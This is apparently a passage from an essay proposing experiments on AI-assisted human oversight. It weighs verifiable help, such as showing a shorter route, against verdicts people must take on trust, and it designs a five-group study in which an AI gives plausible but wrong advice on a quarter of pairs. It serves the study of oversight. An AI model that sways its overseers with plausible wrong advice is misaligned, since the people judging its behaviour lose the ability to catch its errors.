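If people see an AI's help while they judge, the safest kind is help they can check themselves. When they are judging whether behaviour is optimal, the natural choice is to show them a better alternative. To prove that a route is not the best, an AI needs to show only one shorter route from the same square, and the labeller can count the moves. Proving that a route is the best means ruling out every other route, which the labeller would usually have to take on trust. Showing a better alternative can therefore expose near-optimal behaviour without requiring much trust, as long as people can tell that the alternative is better. They can do this on a grid, but when they are judging two good backflips, the alternative is a third clip that is hard to compare with the others.

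None of these studies asked people to compare optimal behaviour with near-optimal behaviour. A direct test could use delivery routes or chess endgames, where a computer knows the best decision but most people don't. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks of a similar kind for testing oversight, in which experts can supply the answers and non-experts do the judging. Each pair would contain one optimal segment and one with a small regret, such as a single wasted move. The researchers would randomly assign people to five groups:

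- no help
- the AI's verdict with its reasons
- a better alternative to one of the segments, if the AI claims to have found one, with no verdict
- a critique that names a specific mistake
- the verdict with its reasons, but only after the person has given a first answer

The AI would have to be wrong on a known share of the pairs, perhaps a quarter. Some of its mistakes should be plausible, such as recommending a shortcut through a roadblock, because people will easily reject absurd advice. Every pair should also get the same number of judgements in each group. In an early version of their analysis, Shi and colleagues had about seven unaided judgements per question on one dataset but only about three with help, and the extra judgements made unaided people look more accurate than they were.

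The main result would be accuracy on the pairs where the AI is wrong. If unaided people are right on 73% of these pairs and help lowers that to 60%, about 200 independent answers in each group would usually be enough to detect the drop. If the AI is wrong on a quarter of all pairs, each group would need to judge about 800 pairs in total, or more if each person judges many. The researchers should then repeat the test with practised labellers. If help raised accuracy where the AI is right without lowering it where the AI is wrong, that would be good evidence that people had seen the difference for themselves.
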